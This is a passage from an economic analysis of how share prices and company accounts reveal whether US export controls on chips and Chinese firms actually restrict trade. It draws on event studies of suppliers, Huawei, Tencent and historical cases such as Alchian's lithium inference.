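For chip restrictions, such options are hard to find. Puts with very low strikes also insure against market crashes, so they keep some value whatever BIS does. Langer and Lemoine therefore prefer calls, which suit events that raise a share's price, such as lifting a rule. Their method also works best for large price movements, so it is poorly suited to a rule that moves a chipmaker's shares by 2 per cent. When they applied it to the 2016 US election using all the available options, the estimated probability of the Republican victory exceeded 100 per cent. The estimate settled near 12 per cent only after they limited the sample to companies with very strong positive reactions (43 companies in one version and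 10 in another).

Their other method uses the whole range of strikes to calculate how much investors expect the share price to vary. An upcoming decision adds to this expected variance:

added variance = p / (1 − p) × (price change on the day)²

Before the strict rule, investors expect the share to fall 2.1 per cent if BIS issues the rule and to rise by the same amount if it doesn't. With even odds, the added variance is 2.1², which equals the square of the observed fall. The ratio of the two is p / (1 − p), where p is the probability investors give the rule, so p is 0.5. Nobody expects the weak rule, so there is no added variance before it and p is 0. The method works only if investors know the date of the decision in advance and the share's later volatility doesn't depend on the outcome. A scheduled vote in Congress might meet these conditions, but the H20 licence requirement of April 2025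 would not, because it wasn't announced in advance.

For the 2016 election, both methods gave about 12 per cent, within the range of 7 to 26 per cent from polls, bookmakers and prediction markets. Langer and Lemoine also studied 13 meetings of the oil producers' cartel OPEC. In December 2015 and June 2016, OPEC failed to agree on production quotas and oil prices barely moved. Option prices implied that traders had given each of these outcomes a 96 per cent chance. To correct for this, the price change is divided by the remaining 4 per cent, or 0.04. After correction, these may have been the two most important meetings in the sample, but the estimates are very imprecise because the correction multiplies both the effect and its error by 25. A measured change of 0.2 per cent, give or take 1 percentage point, becomes 5 per cent, give or take 25 points. Option prices can therefore show that a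 small reaction is uninformative, but they often cannot provide a precise estimate of the effect.

### Temporary losses and scarce chips

Both q and k depend on time, because a share price reflects profits many years ahead. Suppose a rule stops every direct sale for two years and then lapses. With constant annual profits and a discount rate of 10 per cent, the first two years account for 17 per cent of the value of those sales, so q is only 0.17. Yet for those two years, a long time in AI development, the Chinese buyer gets processors only through third countries. A small fall in the seller's share price can therefore accompany a severe but temporary shortage.

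The same arithmetic limits how much an order backlog can protect the seller's shares. If a chipmaker can resell every lost chip for one year and none after that, k is only 0.09. Reaching a k of 0.3, as under the strict rule, would take nearly four years of full resale. So Colette Kress may be right that Nvidia's backlog will keep the November 2026 rule from affecting total revenue, and investors may still be right to mark the shares down. Scarcity would leave the share price almost unchanged only if investors expected it to last.

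The seller may also earn less on each chip it resells elsewhere. If a processor costs $10,000 to make and sells for $30,000 in China but $27,000 in the United States, the profit falls from $20,000 to $17,000, so the seller recovers only 85 per cent of its profit even if it resells every unit. TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025) describes the reverse effect when exports are allowed. Because supply was short, Chinese orders would compete with those of existing customers, which might let Nvidia raise its average prices enough to offset the 25 per cent surcharge on the Chinese sales. A restriction removes the Chinese bidders, so it can reduce profit even when every chip is sold.

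If Nvidia loses Chinese orders, it can offer H200s to almost any cloud company, but H20s are harder to resell because American companies can buy something better. Losing the same orders should therefore hurt Nvidia more when it already holds a stock of H20s than when it can use the factory capacity for another processor.

### When the share price hardly moves

A near-zero abnormal return could have at least four explanations. Investors may have fully expected a strict rule, the rule may be weak, the chips may reach China through third countries, or the seller may have more orders than it can fill. The table shows what should happen under each explanation, compared with what would have happened without the rule. It assumes that only one explanation applies and that, except in the top row, the announcement surprised investors.

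| Explanation | Seller's direct sales to China | Seller's total sales | Shares of Chinese rivals | Seller's shares if the government unexpectedly lifts the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full anticipation of a strict rule | Fall | Fall | Rise before the announcement | Rise |
| Weak rule | Hold up | Hold up | Little change | Little change |
| Rerouting | Fall | Hold up | Little change | Little change |
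| More orders than chips | Fall | Hold up | Rise on the announcement | Little change |

The seller's later accounts can distinguish between most of these explanations. Direct sales to China fall under every explanation except a weak rule. Total sales also fall if investors had fully anticipated the control, but hold up if there is rerouting or a backlog. The accounts are least helpful for telling rerouting from a backlog, because in both cases revenue elsewhere replaces the Chinese sales. The share prices of Chinese chip designers can help here, because the designers gain much less from a restriction if foreign processors still arrive through Singapore.

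Rivals' share prices are an imperfect guide, however. They may rise because investors expect Beijing to respond with subsidies or pressure to buy Chinese chips, even if imports continue. They may fall if the same package of controls cuts Chinese chip designers off from foreign factories or tools. Huawei, the most important Chinese rival, has no listed shares. Another test is news of a crackdown on intermediaries, which should lower the seller's share price if rerouting had preserved its sales, but have little effect if American customers had bought the chips instead.

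When a rule is lifted, the rise in the seller's shares helps to show how far investors had anticipated the rule. If the lifting is a complete surprise, the shares should recover the full loss, about 4.2 per cent for the strict rule and 2.1 per cent for the weak one. Dividing the original fall by this recovery gives 1 − a, which is 0.5 for the strict rule and 1 for the weak one. But investors may also anticipate the lifting. If they had given the lifting of the strict rule a 50 per cent chance, the shares would rise only 2.1 per cent, and the rule would again look the same as a weak one whose lifting was a surprise.

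The buyer's government can also distort the comparison, as Beijing did by holding back imports of the H200. According to the research site Octagon AI (2026), Nvidia had delivered no H200s to China by 27 May 2026, although about ten Chinese companies had US licences. An investor who foresaw this would have had little reason to buy Nvidia shares when Washington relaxed the rule, even if the rule had been strict.

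### Earlier inferences from share prices

Economists have used share prices to uncover hidden facts since at least 1954. Armen Alchian, an economist at the US research organisation RAND, wanted to know which metal the government was using in its new hydrogen bomb. His colleagues in engineering would not tell him. He looked up the companies that produced the candidate metals, including lithium, beryllium, thorium and thallium, and followed their share prices. Only the Lithium Corporation of America's shares had risen steeply. Alchian circulated a memo naming lithium, and the head of RAND made him withdraw it.

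No copy of Alchian's study survives, so Newhard (2014), in *The stock market speaks*, reconstructed it from newspaper price lists. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested its first bomb with solid lithium fuel, which exploded with two and a half times the expected force. Within just over three weeks, Lithium Corporation's shares had risen 48 per cent. They ended the month up 28 per cent, compared with 2.3 per cent for the Dow Jones index, and gained 461 per cent over the year. Alchian later remembered a price of about $13 in December 1953, but according to Newhard it was $5.125 then and first passed $13 in late March.

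Alchian was right about lithium, but the share price may have risen for other reasons. Civilian demand for lithium in greases and ceramics was growing quickly, and the company's profit for the first half of 1954 was almost twice that of a year earlier. The secret had also begun to leak by 28 January 1954, when the *Wall Street Journal* described lithium as the key to a new hydrogen bomb and named its producers. *Explosive returns* (Struby, 2024) applied a formal event study to the months before the test and found significant cumulative abnormal returns from mid-November 1953. The result is significant only at the 10 per cent level if the estimation window ends in June instead of July. It may also reflect trading ahead of an earnings report on 30 November, which showed nine-month profits of 26 cents a share, up from 3 cents.

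Alchian had two advantages that researchers studying chip controls lack. He could choose from a short list of metals, and Lithium Corporation did little besides produce one of them. Nvidia sells to customers all over the world, so a change in its Chinese sales affects its share price much less than a change in demand for lithium affected Lithium Corporation's.

DellaVigna and La Ferrara (2010), in *Detecting Illegal Arms Trade*, examined whether arms companies were breaking United Nations embargoes, a question closer to chip diversion. They identified 18 events that suddenly worsened or eased conflicts in eight countries under embargo, and measured the abnormal returns of 153 arms companies over three days. When fighting worsens, a company that obeys the embargo should lose value because the embargo is likely to last longer, while one that sells illegally should gain from the extra demand.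 The economists had no data on illegal sales, so they used corruption in a company's home country as a proxy for how easily it could break the rules.

When a conflict worsened, shares in companies from low-corruption countries fell by 0.42 per cent on average, while those in companies from high-corruption countries rose by 0.73 per cent. As predicted, the low-corruption group fell in 14 of the 18 events and the high-corruption group rose in 13. DellaVigna and La Ferrara repeated the analysis on 396 placebo dates and found a difference this large between the groups on only one. They found no such difference for events outside embargo periods, which makes it less likely that the groups reacted differently simply because they sold different kinds of weapons. The losses in low-corruption countries also suggest that the embargoes were at least partly effective, since those shares would have had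 no reason to fall if the companies could sell freely.

The results are averages, so they do not show that any particular company broke an embargo. They also depend on investors knowing about illegal sales, an assumption DellaVigna and La Ferrara could not test. Their estimate of $1 million to $3 million in annual profit per company rests on an assumed 20 to 40 per cent change in arms demand after each event. The method cannot distinguish direct sales from sales through intermediaries. That is a serious problem for prosecuting a company but a smaller one for judging whether a restriction binds, because the weapons arrive either way.

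The result depended on the choice of groups. In a 2007 version of the study, DellaVigna and La Ferrara found no significant effect across all companies because gains and losses offset each other. An average over all chip suppliers could hide a similar split between those that lose Chinese orders and those that supply intermediaries.

A comparable test for chips would need news that changes the value of rerouted sales but not the value of lawful direct sales. The addition of an alleged intermediary to the Entity List comes close. If shares of companies that sold heavily through Southeast Asia fell more than those of other suppliers on the day of the listing, investors probably believed that some of those sales ended up in China. BIS's listing of Megaspeed in November 2026 might have provided such a test, but the agency announced its remote-access rule in the same month, and that rule threatened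 lawful sales to the same region.

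## Shares and accounts of US suppliers after a Chinese customer is blacklisted

When BIS blacklists a Chinese company, researchers can identify its US suppliers and compare them with similar companies that did not supply it. In the most complete study so far, Crosignani and colleagues measured how the suppliers' share prices reacted and then examined the suppliers' later accounts, bank loans and customers, so readers can compare what investors expected with what happened.

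### The sample

The study covers Chinese additions to three BIS lists: the Entity List; the Military End User List, for companies whose purchases BIS thinks may serve a military; and the Unverified List, for companies whose use of US goods BIS could not check. The lists contained 732 different Chinese entities, 235 of them universities and other institutions. Crosignani and colleagues searched for these entities' suppliers in FactSet Revere, a commercial database that draws on company filings, investor presentations, websites and news reports, but found suppliers for only 92. The final share-price sample has 156 US suppliers and 250 events from 2010 to 2022, where one event is one supplier's reaction to one announcement.

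Suppliers are more likely to disclose contracts with large, well-known customers such as Huawei than with small distributors in Shenzhen, so the recorded links are probably more valuable than the missing ones and the average loss may look too large. Missing links can also make the loss look too small in the comparisons of accounts, because a company with an undisclosed blacklisted customer may count as unaffected. The database is of little use for studying rerouting, since few resellers that send restricted goods to China will appear in a press release.

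Most of the events took place before the first broad chip rule. The blacklisted customers were mainly in telecommunications, transport and electronic equipment, and the suppliers mainly in electronics and industrial machinery. AI processors probably made up a small part of the sales at stake.

### The fall in share prices

Crosignani and colleagues measured abnormal returns from 10 days before each announcement to 20 days after it. They used the Fama-French three-factor model and the five-factor version, which adds factors for profitability and investment.

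| Days | Three-factor model | Five-factor model |
|---|---|---|
| −10 to −1 | −1.1% | −0.7% |
| 0 to +20 | −2.5% | −2.7% |
| Whole window | −3.6% | −3.4% |

The study's headline figure of −2.5 per cent covers only the announcement and the 20 days after it. Most of the fall came quickly. In the five-factor model, the cumulative abnormal return from day −10 to day +2 was already −2.7 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval −3.8 to −1.5), with about 2 points of the fall on days 0 to 2.

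Crosignani and colleagues conclude that the shares did not move abnormally before the announcements. The five-factor model supports this conclusion, with a confidence interval of −1.5 to 0.3 per cent for the ten earlier days. The three-factor result is less clear. Its average CAR for those days is −1.1 per cent, with a standard deviation of 8.2 per cent across the 250 events. This gives a standard error of about 0.5 per cent, so the average is just significant. If the shares had kept drifting down at that rate, they would have lost another 2.3 per cent over the next 21 days, almost the whole measured reaction. But a steady drift would not produce a sudden fall on days 0 to 2, so the announcements must explain a good part of the reaction.

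Reactions also varied widely around the average. In a quarter of the events the supplier's shares fell by at least 8.1 per cent relative to the three-factor prediction, and in another quarter they beat it by at least 2.4 per cent. With a standard deviation of 10.3 per cent, the 95 per cent confidence interval around the average of −2.5 per cent runs from about −3.8 to −1.2 per cent. That calculation treats the 250 events as independent, but many share a date because a customer such as Huawei has many US suppliers, so the true interval is probably wider.

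Other studies also found losses. Allen examined the measures against the telecommunications companies ZTE and Huawei and the AI and surveillance companies that BIS listed in 2019, and found that US suppliers' risk-adjusted returns fell by 2.2 percentage points. Liu and colleagues found negative CARs for US suppliers. The three results are not independent, because the studies share some events, above all the Huawei listing of May 2019.

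Allen also found that suppliers with closer ties to the sanctioned companies lost more value, so bad news about the whole sector is unlikely to explain the result. But the fall may not be entirely due to lost orders. Allen says a supplier's value may drop because of lost revenue, damage to its reputation or doubts about its business model, and only lost revenue means that the rule stops sales to the blacklisted customer.

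### Lost profits or selling pressure

A share price can also fall because large shareholders sell quickly. *Navigating Geoeconomic Risk* (Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli, 2025) examines US equity mutual funds from 2010 to 2023. The sample includes 125 suppliers whose shares the funds held when BIS blacklisted a customer. Actively managed funds were more likely to sell these suppliers' shares in the same month, though they usually sold only part of their holdings. Within three months, they also tended to sell shares in other US exporters to China whose customers BIS had not blacklisted. Index funds, which must hold whatever is in their benchmark, showed no such response.

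In those months, a fund with an extra 2.5 per cent of its portfolio in affected suppliers had a monthly return 0.22 percentage points lower than that of funds with the same investment style. A 3.6 per cent fall in those suppliers' shares would account for only 0.09 points of this, so the rest must have come from other holdings. Adjusting for the five Fama-French factors reduces the estimate to 0.09 points, so most of the difference seems to reflect wider market movements that hit these funds harder.

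In the September 2026 revision of *Navigating Geoeconomic Risk*, Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli add that the suppliers' share prices later recovered. They write that the funds' selling may have temporarily pushed prices too low, or that investors may have demanded a higher return for owning companies exposed to geopolitical risk.

A share could fall for either reason even if the company lost no sales. Suppose a share pays $5 a year for ever and investors require a return of 5 per cent, so it is worth $100. If they require 5.13 per cent instead, the share falls 2.5 per cent, to about $97.50, with no change in the company's profits. The higher return would then add only 0.13 percentage points a year, too little to produce a visible recovery. A recovery within months therefore points to selling pressure, or to a fear that soon passed. It could also mean that investors overestimated the lost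 sales and corrected themselves as results came in. In each case, the fall in the first 20 days overstates the lasting damage to the suppliers.

### The total of $130 billion

Crosignani and colleagues calculate that the average affected supplier lost $857 million in market value, which they multiply by 156 suppliers to get a total of about $130 billion. The two figures imply that the average supplier was worth roughly $34 billion before the announcement.

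Multiplying the average percentage fall in share price by the average company value and the number of suppliers gives the right total loss if large and small suppliers fall by the same percentage. Suppose instead that nine suppliers worth $1 billion each fall by 3 per cent, and a tenth worth $300 billion does not move. Together they lose $0.27 billion. But the average fall is 2.7 per cent and the average value is $30.9 billion, so this method gives a total of $8.3 billion, about thirty times too much. If the largest suppliers fall more than the rest, the method can instead give a total that is too low.

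The suppliers in the study had average total assets of $15 billion but a median of only $1.9 billion, so a few very large companies account for most of the dollar total. Large companies usually depend less on any one customer, which suggests that their shares should fall by a smaller percentage and that the $130 billion estimate is too high. But the calculation could also make the estimate too low, because it counts each supplier once although the average supplier went through 1.6 events. Statistical error alone gives a range of about $65 billion to $200 billion.

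A safer total would add up each supplier's own loss in dollars. The study appeared in the *Journal of Financial Economics* in January 2026. In that version's abstract, Crosignani and colleagues call the losses in market value sizeable and no longer give the $130 billion figure.

### Revenue, profit and jobs

The suppliers' accounts are a second measure of how far the restrictions bound them. Crosignani and colleagues compared 126 US suppliers of blacklisted Chinese customers with other US exporters to China in the same industry and size group, from three years before the blacklisting to three years after. Relative to the comparison companies, the suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6 per cent and their employment by 6.6 per cent. Cash flow fell by 20 per cent of its average, and operating profit by 25 per cent, although the profit result is significant only at the 10 per cent level. Investment did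 not fall.

Banks also became more cautious. In confidential Federal Reserve data on 71 affected borrowers, term loans fell by almost half relative to the comparison companies, and banks charged higher interest margins and lent for shorter periods. Credit lines did not change significantly.

These losses look too large for the fall in share prices. If a company permanently loses a fifth of its profit, its shares should fall by about 20 per cent, but these fell by only 2.5 per cent. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, losing a fifth of profit for three years would lower the share price by 5 per cent, and a fall of 2.5 per cent corresponds to less than a year and a half of such losses. Perhaps investors had already expected half of the damage. The shares recovered as the bad results came in, which suggests that investors had not been too optimistic. The comparison of accounts may also pick up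 other troubles that these suppliers had at the same time.

The way cases were selected makes it more likely that a supplier's unrelated bad news is counted as an effect of the export control. BIS often blacklists a parent company first and its subsidiaries later, so a supplier can go through several events with the same customer. To isolate the event that mattered commercially, Crosignani and colleagues kept a case in their analysis of the accounts only if the first listing produced the supplier's largest share-price fall. This removed 17 of the 156 cases. If a supplier issued a profit warning in the week of the first listing, its shares would fall sharply, the case would stay in the sample, and the weak revenue of the following years would count as an effect of the export control. A supplier whose shares barely moved at the first listing would be more likely to drop out. The results are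 reported to be similar but noisier with all the cases included, so the selection probably inflates the estimated effects but is not the only reason they appear.

### Customers lost and not replaced

The database also records when each supplier gained or lost a customer. The table shows the study's coefficients as percentage changes relative to the comparison companies. Where there are two figures, they come from different sets of statistical controls.

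| Outcome after a blacklisting | Change |
|---|---|
| **US suppliers** | |
| Links ended with all Chinese customers | +77% to +101% |
| Links ended with Chinese customers not on the lists | +45% to +75% |
| New Chinese customers | −38% to −41% |
| Total customers | −13% |
| US customers | −9% to −11%, not significant |
| **Blacklisted Chinese companies** | |
| Links ended with US suppliers | +70% to +76% |
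| New Chinese suppliers | +49% to +60% |
| Total suppliers | 0% to +7%, not significant |
| **Non-US suppliers of blacklisted companies** | |
| Revenue, suppliers in US-allied countries | +14% to +17% |
| Revenue, suppliers in all countries outside the US | +3% to +5%, at most weakly significant |

(The text of the study puts the fall in new Chinese customers at 60 to 68 per cent, but its coefficients of −0.47 and −0.52 correspond to 38 and 41 per cent.)

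The US suppliers also cut ties with Chinese customers that BIS had not blacklisted. According to Crosignani and colleagues, the suppliers may have feared that these customers would be blacklisted next, or would pass the goods on to a blacklisted company and leave the supplier liable. Such caution makes a listing restrict more trade than its text requires, because suppliers give up lawful sales to unlisted Chinese companies. It also closes some of the simplest routes for diversion within China. The evidence that suppliers cut ties with unlisted customers is weaker than the evidence for the cuts as a whole, since two of the three estimates are significant only at the 10 per cent level.

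Over the next three years the suppliers found no replacements. Their number of US customers didn't rise, and neither did the share of their customers in Europe or allied Asian countries. In the model above, k, the seller's ability to make up for lost Chinese sales elsewhere, was close to zero. But the database counts customers, not dollars, so it would miss a supplier that sold more to its existing US customers. The fall in revenue suggests that any such sales were too small to make up for the loss.

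The affected suppliers' customer counts fell by 13 per cent relative to the comparison companies, but Chinese companies made up on average only 9.4 per cent of their customers. Losing every Chinese customer would not explain the whole fall, so the suppliers must also have lost customers elsewhere, or gained them more slowly than the comparison companies did. This may be another sign that they were struggling for reasons unrelated to China. But an export control can also damage a company's other business, for example by reducing its sales volume and so raising its unit costs.

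Research on Russia suggests that export controls can hurt US suppliers. *CTRL+EXP+DEL*, a 2026 US Census Bureau working paper, examines the controls that Washington placed on exports to Russia in 2014. It uses records of individual export transactions, which are far more complete than public disclosures. The affected US companies became less likely to export the targeted goods to Russia. They also exported less to other countries and had smaller payrolls.

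The lack of replacement customers does not apply well to advanced processors, because they remain scarce. It probably applies better to a supplier that designs a component for a Huawei base station, or to toolmakers, whose machines only a few factories in the world can use.

### Where the blacklisted companies turned

The blacklisted Chinese companies ended more links with US suppliers and formed more links with Chinese ones, so their total number of suppliers hardly changed. Crosignani and colleagues infer that the Chinese companies adjusted faster than the American ones, perhaps because the Chinese state coordinated some of the changes.

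A restriction can bind a buyer even if its number of suppliers holds steady. A company that replaces an American processor with a Chinese one half as fast has the same number of suppliers but less computing power. Another may pay more for a part of the same quality. The journal version adds that the reorganisation of Chinese supply chains had costs. The estimates are also imprecise. They rest on 211 annual observations of blacklisted companies, and even the estimate closest to zero is compatible with anything from a 19 per cent fall in the number of suppliers to a 24 per cent rise.

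Companies outside the United States that already supplied the blacklisted companies had higher revenue afterwards. The increase was clearest for suppliers in allied countries such as Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, whose products are probably the closest substitutes for American ones. Crosignani and colleagues give the example of the Dutch company ASML, which makes the lithography machines that print circuits on silicon. Chinese chipmakers bought its equipment for years while the United States restricted American technology, until the Dutch government imposed its own controls.

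When such substitution occurs, the restrictions bind the American seller much more than the Chinese buyer. Unlike diversion, substitution is lawful as long as the foreign product falls outside US rules. But the data cover each supplier's total revenue, not its sales to the blacklisted customers, so an Asian chip company that supplied Huawei may have grown because of the worldwide chip shortage of 2020 to 2022 instead of substitution. Comparing it with companies in the same broad industry removes only part of the shortage's effect, since an industry here can include both chipmakers and makers of household appliances.

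Marco Macchiavelli, one of the study's authors, has argued that controls of this kind hurt American companies. A reply in *Back & Forth 5*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, accepts that the controls reduce sales and profits but considers the companies' position relative to foreign competitors more important. On this view, the worst outcome is a foreign rival that undercuts the controls and helps China reach the technological frontier sooner. The higher revenue in allied countries is evidence that this risk was real, and it supports the reply's conclusion that controls need to block foreign sources too. It doesn't support treating US suppliers' losses as minor, because a company that loses revenue to a foreign competitor also loses ground relative to that competitor.

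### Huawei's suppliers

Averages across all suppliers combine companies that made very different choices. *Navigating Targeted Sanctions* (Bai and Li, 2026) sorts Huawei's US suppliers by what they did after the restrictions. BIS listed Huawei in May 2019, but the paper dates the real restriction to 2020 because BIS at first issued temporary licences that allowed many kinds of sales to continue. In the second half of 2020, the broad temporary licence lapsed and the foreign direct product rule extended the controls to many goods made abroad. Investors who sold in May 2019 were therefore pricing a rule that took more than a year to take full effect.

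Of the 40 US companies that had supplied Huawei before 2018, 19 kept doing so throughout 2020 to 2023 and 21 stopped at some point. Another 12 became suppliers for the first time. Bai and Li had usable accounts for 39 of these 52 companies and compared them with 506 competitors that had never supplied Huawei. They measured profitability by operating profit before depreciation as a percentage of total assets, which averaged about 6 per cent in the sample.

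| Group | Companies | Difference in profitability from competitors, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued | 15 | −1.2 | −4.9 to +2.6 |
| Stopped | 14 | −0.5 | −3.3 to +2.4 |
| Started | 10 | +4.5 | +1.8 to +7.3 |
| All suppliers | 39 | 0.0 | −2.5 to +2.4 |

The result for all suppliers is too imprecise to contradict the losses that Crosignani and colleagues found. They estimated that cash flow and operating profit fell by 1.6 to 1.7 per cent of assets, which lies well inside the interval for the 39 companies. The revenue estimate for the same group is close to zero, but its interval runs from a fall of about 11 per cent to a rise of about 13 per cent, which includes the fall of 8.6 per cent. The group also includes the ten new suppliers, which had no Huawei sales to lose. Their gains raise the average but are not evidence about the cost to companies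 that were already selling to Huawei.

Bai and Li explain the differences with real options theory, which treats a business decision that is costly to reverse as an option to use now or keep for later. A supplier with many other customers loses little by leaving Huawei, while one with few alternatives will tend to stay, sell less while the rules are strict and wait for them to ease. As the theory predicts, companies with more customers in Huawei's industry were more likely to leave, and companies with less debt were more likely to start supplying. Spending on lobbying predicted neither choice.

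The companies that stopped were therefore the ones that could best afford it, and their steady profits don't show what the others would have lost by leaving. Bai and Li also lacked the data to include companies that stopped in 2020, when the rules tightened most, so all 14 in the sample left between 2021 and 2023. By 2023, the revenue of the companies that continued had fallen significantly behind that of their competitors, but the difference in profitability was not significant.

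The new suppliers' gain is surprisingly large. For a company with $1 billion in assets, 4.5 percentage points means an extra $45 million of operating profit a year. At a 30 per cent margin, earning that much would take about $150 million in additional sales to Huawei. Because there are only ten of these companies, a few that were growing quickly for other reasons could produce the result, and companies that take on a difficult new customer may well be already expanding. Bai and Li compare them with competitors in the same product markets, which controls for a general chip boom but not for an individual company's success.

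If the gain is partly real, some of the revenue that one American supplier lost went to another. This would also affect Crosignani and colleagues' comparison of company accounts. If an affected supplier loses 4 per cent of its revenue and a comparison company gains 4 per cent by taking over the business, they differ by 8 percentage points, twice the first company's loss, even though American suppliers as a group have lost nothing.

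Huawei lost 21 US suppliers and gained 12. US suppliers' sales to Huawei after the listing could be lawful, because the Entity List requires a licence only for goods under US control and BIS granted some licences. The supplier count also gives a maker of simple connectors the same weight as a maker of advanced processors, so Huawei could keep most of its American suppliers and still lose the few whose chips it could not replace.

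## Shares and accounts of Chinese companies

A restriction should lower the share price of a Chinese company that loses access to American goods and raise the share prices of Chinese companies that make substitutes. Shares in the restricted company's existing Chinese suppliers could rise or fall. Suppose a phone maker spends 100 million yuan a year on American chips and 50 million on Chinese casings, and a blacklisting forces it to make 20 per cent fewer phones. The casing maker loses 10 million yuan in annual sales, while a Chinese chip designer can gain up to 80 million.

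A Chinese phone maker has little reason to switch to Chinese chips while American ones keep arriving, so a rise in a Chinese chip designer's share price suggests that investors expect a shortage, unless they are counting on subsidies or patriotic buying. Comparing makers of substitutes with other technology companies that are just as likely to receive subsidies would rule out subsidies as the explanation, but not patriotic buying, which also favours companies whose products compete with American ones.

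### Tencent and other Chinese shares

The clearest share-price reaction to a restriction on a Chinese company comes from outside the chip industry. On 6 August 2020, President Trump issued an order that would ban US transactions involving WeChat, the messaging app owned by the Chinese group Tencent, after 45 days. He issued a similar order against the video app TikTok the same day. The press had expected the TikTok order but had hardly mentioned Tencent, so Tencent's share price would have reflected little of the effect beforehand. Crippa, Kalyanpur and Newman (2025), in *Financial Sanction Spillovers and Firm Interdependence*, estimate Tencent's abnormal return on the next trading day at −8.4 per cent (p = 0.009). The shares did not recover the loss within the week.

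The order concerned an app rather than Tencent's supplies, so the fall is not evidence about chips. The reaction of other Chinese companies' shares is more useful, because it shows whether investors treat a measure against one company as a threat to all. Two studies by overlapping teams reached opposite conclusions about this. *Estimating the Boundaries of Economic Coercion in the US-China Relationship*, an earlier working paper by Kalyanpur, Newman and Zhang, found no significant spillover.

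| | Earlier working paper | 2025 study |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies traded in the US | 168 | 208 |
| Benchmark | S&P 500 index | Selected S&P 500 shares, chosen separately for each company |
| Estimation window | Days −90 to −5 | Days −30 to −3 |
| Average first-day abnormal return | −3% | −2.0% |
| Precision | p = 0.12 | 95% confidence interval −3.0% to −1.0% |

The earlier estimate is the larger of the two, so the studies disagree about precision rather than the size of the fall. Kalyanpur and colleagues used a test with Kolari and Pynnönen's correction for correlated returns. Crippa and colleagues tried to reduce the correlation by giving each company its own benchmark, and report that their result holds with other models and estimation windows. But a benchmark built from American shares cannot capture news that affects only Chinese ones, such as a US government working group's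 recommendation on 6 August to delist Chinese companies whose audits American inspectors could not check. Chinese companies' shares probably fell by 2 or 3 per cent, but the WeChat order may not have caused all of the fall.

Companies with closer ties to Tencent seem to have lost more. The first-day abnormal return was −3.3 per cent for 38 companies that relied on WeChat for revenue and −2.7 per cent for 29 companies in which Tencent held shares. These groups overlap with each other and with the 208 Chinese companies, as do their confidence intervals, so the ranking is uncertain.

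The working paper's average loss of more than 20 per cent for targeted companies is a misleading measure of the damage to Chinese companies, because it combines Tencent with Fastly, an American company that earned about 12 per cent of its revenue from TikTok. Tencent alone lost 12 per cent over five days.

### Suppliers of blacklisted companies

Liu and colleagues compared the Chinese and American suppliers of companies that BIS had put on the Entity List. They identified the Chinese suppliers from a database of the largest suppliers and customers disclosed by companies on Chinese exchanges. They included suppliers that a blacklisted company had named and suppliers that had named a blacklisted company as a customer. The table shows cumulative abnormal returns (CARs) from the three-factor model, with t-statistics corrected for correlation between companies.

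| Days | 62 Chinese suppliers | t | 111 US suppliers | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.56% | −0.04 | −1.03% | −1.98 |
| 0 to +1 | −0.09% | −0.07 | −2.02% | −2.47 |
| 0 to +5 | +2.25% | 1.49 | −2.70% | −2.78 |
| −2 to +2 | +2.26% | 2.46 | −2.34% | −2.16 |
| −5 to +5 | +3.48% | 2.01 | −2.93% | −1.80 |

(The text of the draft gives −2.70 per cent for US suppliers over the full 11 days, but in its table that figure belongs to days 0 to +5.)

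Over 11 days the Chinese suppliers gained about as much, in percentage terms, as the American ones lost. The timing is less convincing, because US suppliers lost 2 per cent on the day of the announcement and the day after, when the Chinese suppliers did not gain. About 1.2 points of the Chinese gain came in the two days before the announcement and 2.3 points on days 2 to 5. The news may have leaked, or investors may have needed a few days to work out who would replace the Americans. The gain may also be due to chance, since Liu and colleagues tested ten overlapping windows for the Chinese suppliers and only two reach the 5 per cent significance level. They marked their January 2025 draft as very preliminary.

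The Tencent case suggests another problem. If a blacklisting lowers Chinese shares in general, an unaffected supplier appears to gain relative to the benchmark. This can explain only part of the result, because the suppliers' raw returns also rose.

The sample is also not well suited to the substitute test. The database records who sells to whom but not whether the product competes with an American one, so the average mixes casing makers with chip designers. About a third of the Chinese suppliers make specialised equipment. BIS had blacklisted some of the suppliers' customers over human rights in Xinjiang or territorial disputes in the South China Sea rather than over technology. A positive average would be fairly strong evidence of substitution if it were reliable, because the casing makers' losses lower the average.

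The suppliers' accounts are weak evidence for the same conclusion. Liu and colleagues estimate that the suppliers' return on assets rose by 0.9 percentage points relative to other companies after controlling for company characteristics, but by a statistically insignificant 0.3 points without those controls. The average return on assets in the comparison group was 5.8 per cent, so 0.9 points would mean about 15 per cent more profit. If that gain were permanent and investors had foreseen it, the shares should have risen by much more than 3.5 per cent. The suppliers did not hire significantly more people.

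### Chipmakers and chip designers

Blacklistings are of little use for judging broad chip rules, which affect all Chinese buyers at once. A broad rule should lower the share prices of companies that need American tools or need factories that use them. Shares in the contract chipmakers SMIC and Hua Hong and the chip designer Shanghai Fudan fell in Hong Kong on 10 October 2022, the first trading day after BIS released the first broad chip rule. BIS had already blacklisted SMIC in 2020, so SMIC's share price probably reflected part of the damage before the rule came out.

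Press reports of falls like these are weaker evidence than an event study, because they usually give only the raw return and journalists tend to pick the day's biggest losers. SMIC and Shanghai Fudan also trade in Shanghai, but the exchange there had closed for a national holiday after 30 September, so the first return after the rule also includes ten days of other news. Hong Kong was open for most of the holiday week, so its prices are the better measure.

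How shares in Cambricon, a Chinese designer of AI processors, should react to a rule depends on what the rule covers. The H20 licence requirement of April 2025 removed a competing product without affecting Cambricon's supplies, so it should have raised the company's value. The remote-access rule of November 2026 should have done the same, because a Chinese developer that can no longer rent Nvidia processors in Malaysia has to find others. But a rule that stops foreign factories from making advanced chips for Chinese designers hurts Cambricon, which is on the Entity List. Chinese toolmakers can also gain or lose from the controls. The December 2024 package kept some American machines out of Chinese factories, which helps the toolmakers' sales, but it also blacklisted several of them.

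Relaxing a restriction offers a better test of whether a maker of substitute chips benefited from a shortage. If Cambricon's shares fell when Washington let Nvidia's H20 back into China in July 2025, while shares in Chinese chip designers that do not compete with Nvidia held steady, this would suggest investors believed the restriction had been keeping processors out of China. Subsidies could not easily explain the fall, unless investors expected Beijing to withdraw them once Nvidia returned. The H200 announcement of December 2025 is less suitable because Beijing then held back imports of the chip.

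### Sales, jobs and assets after a blacklisting

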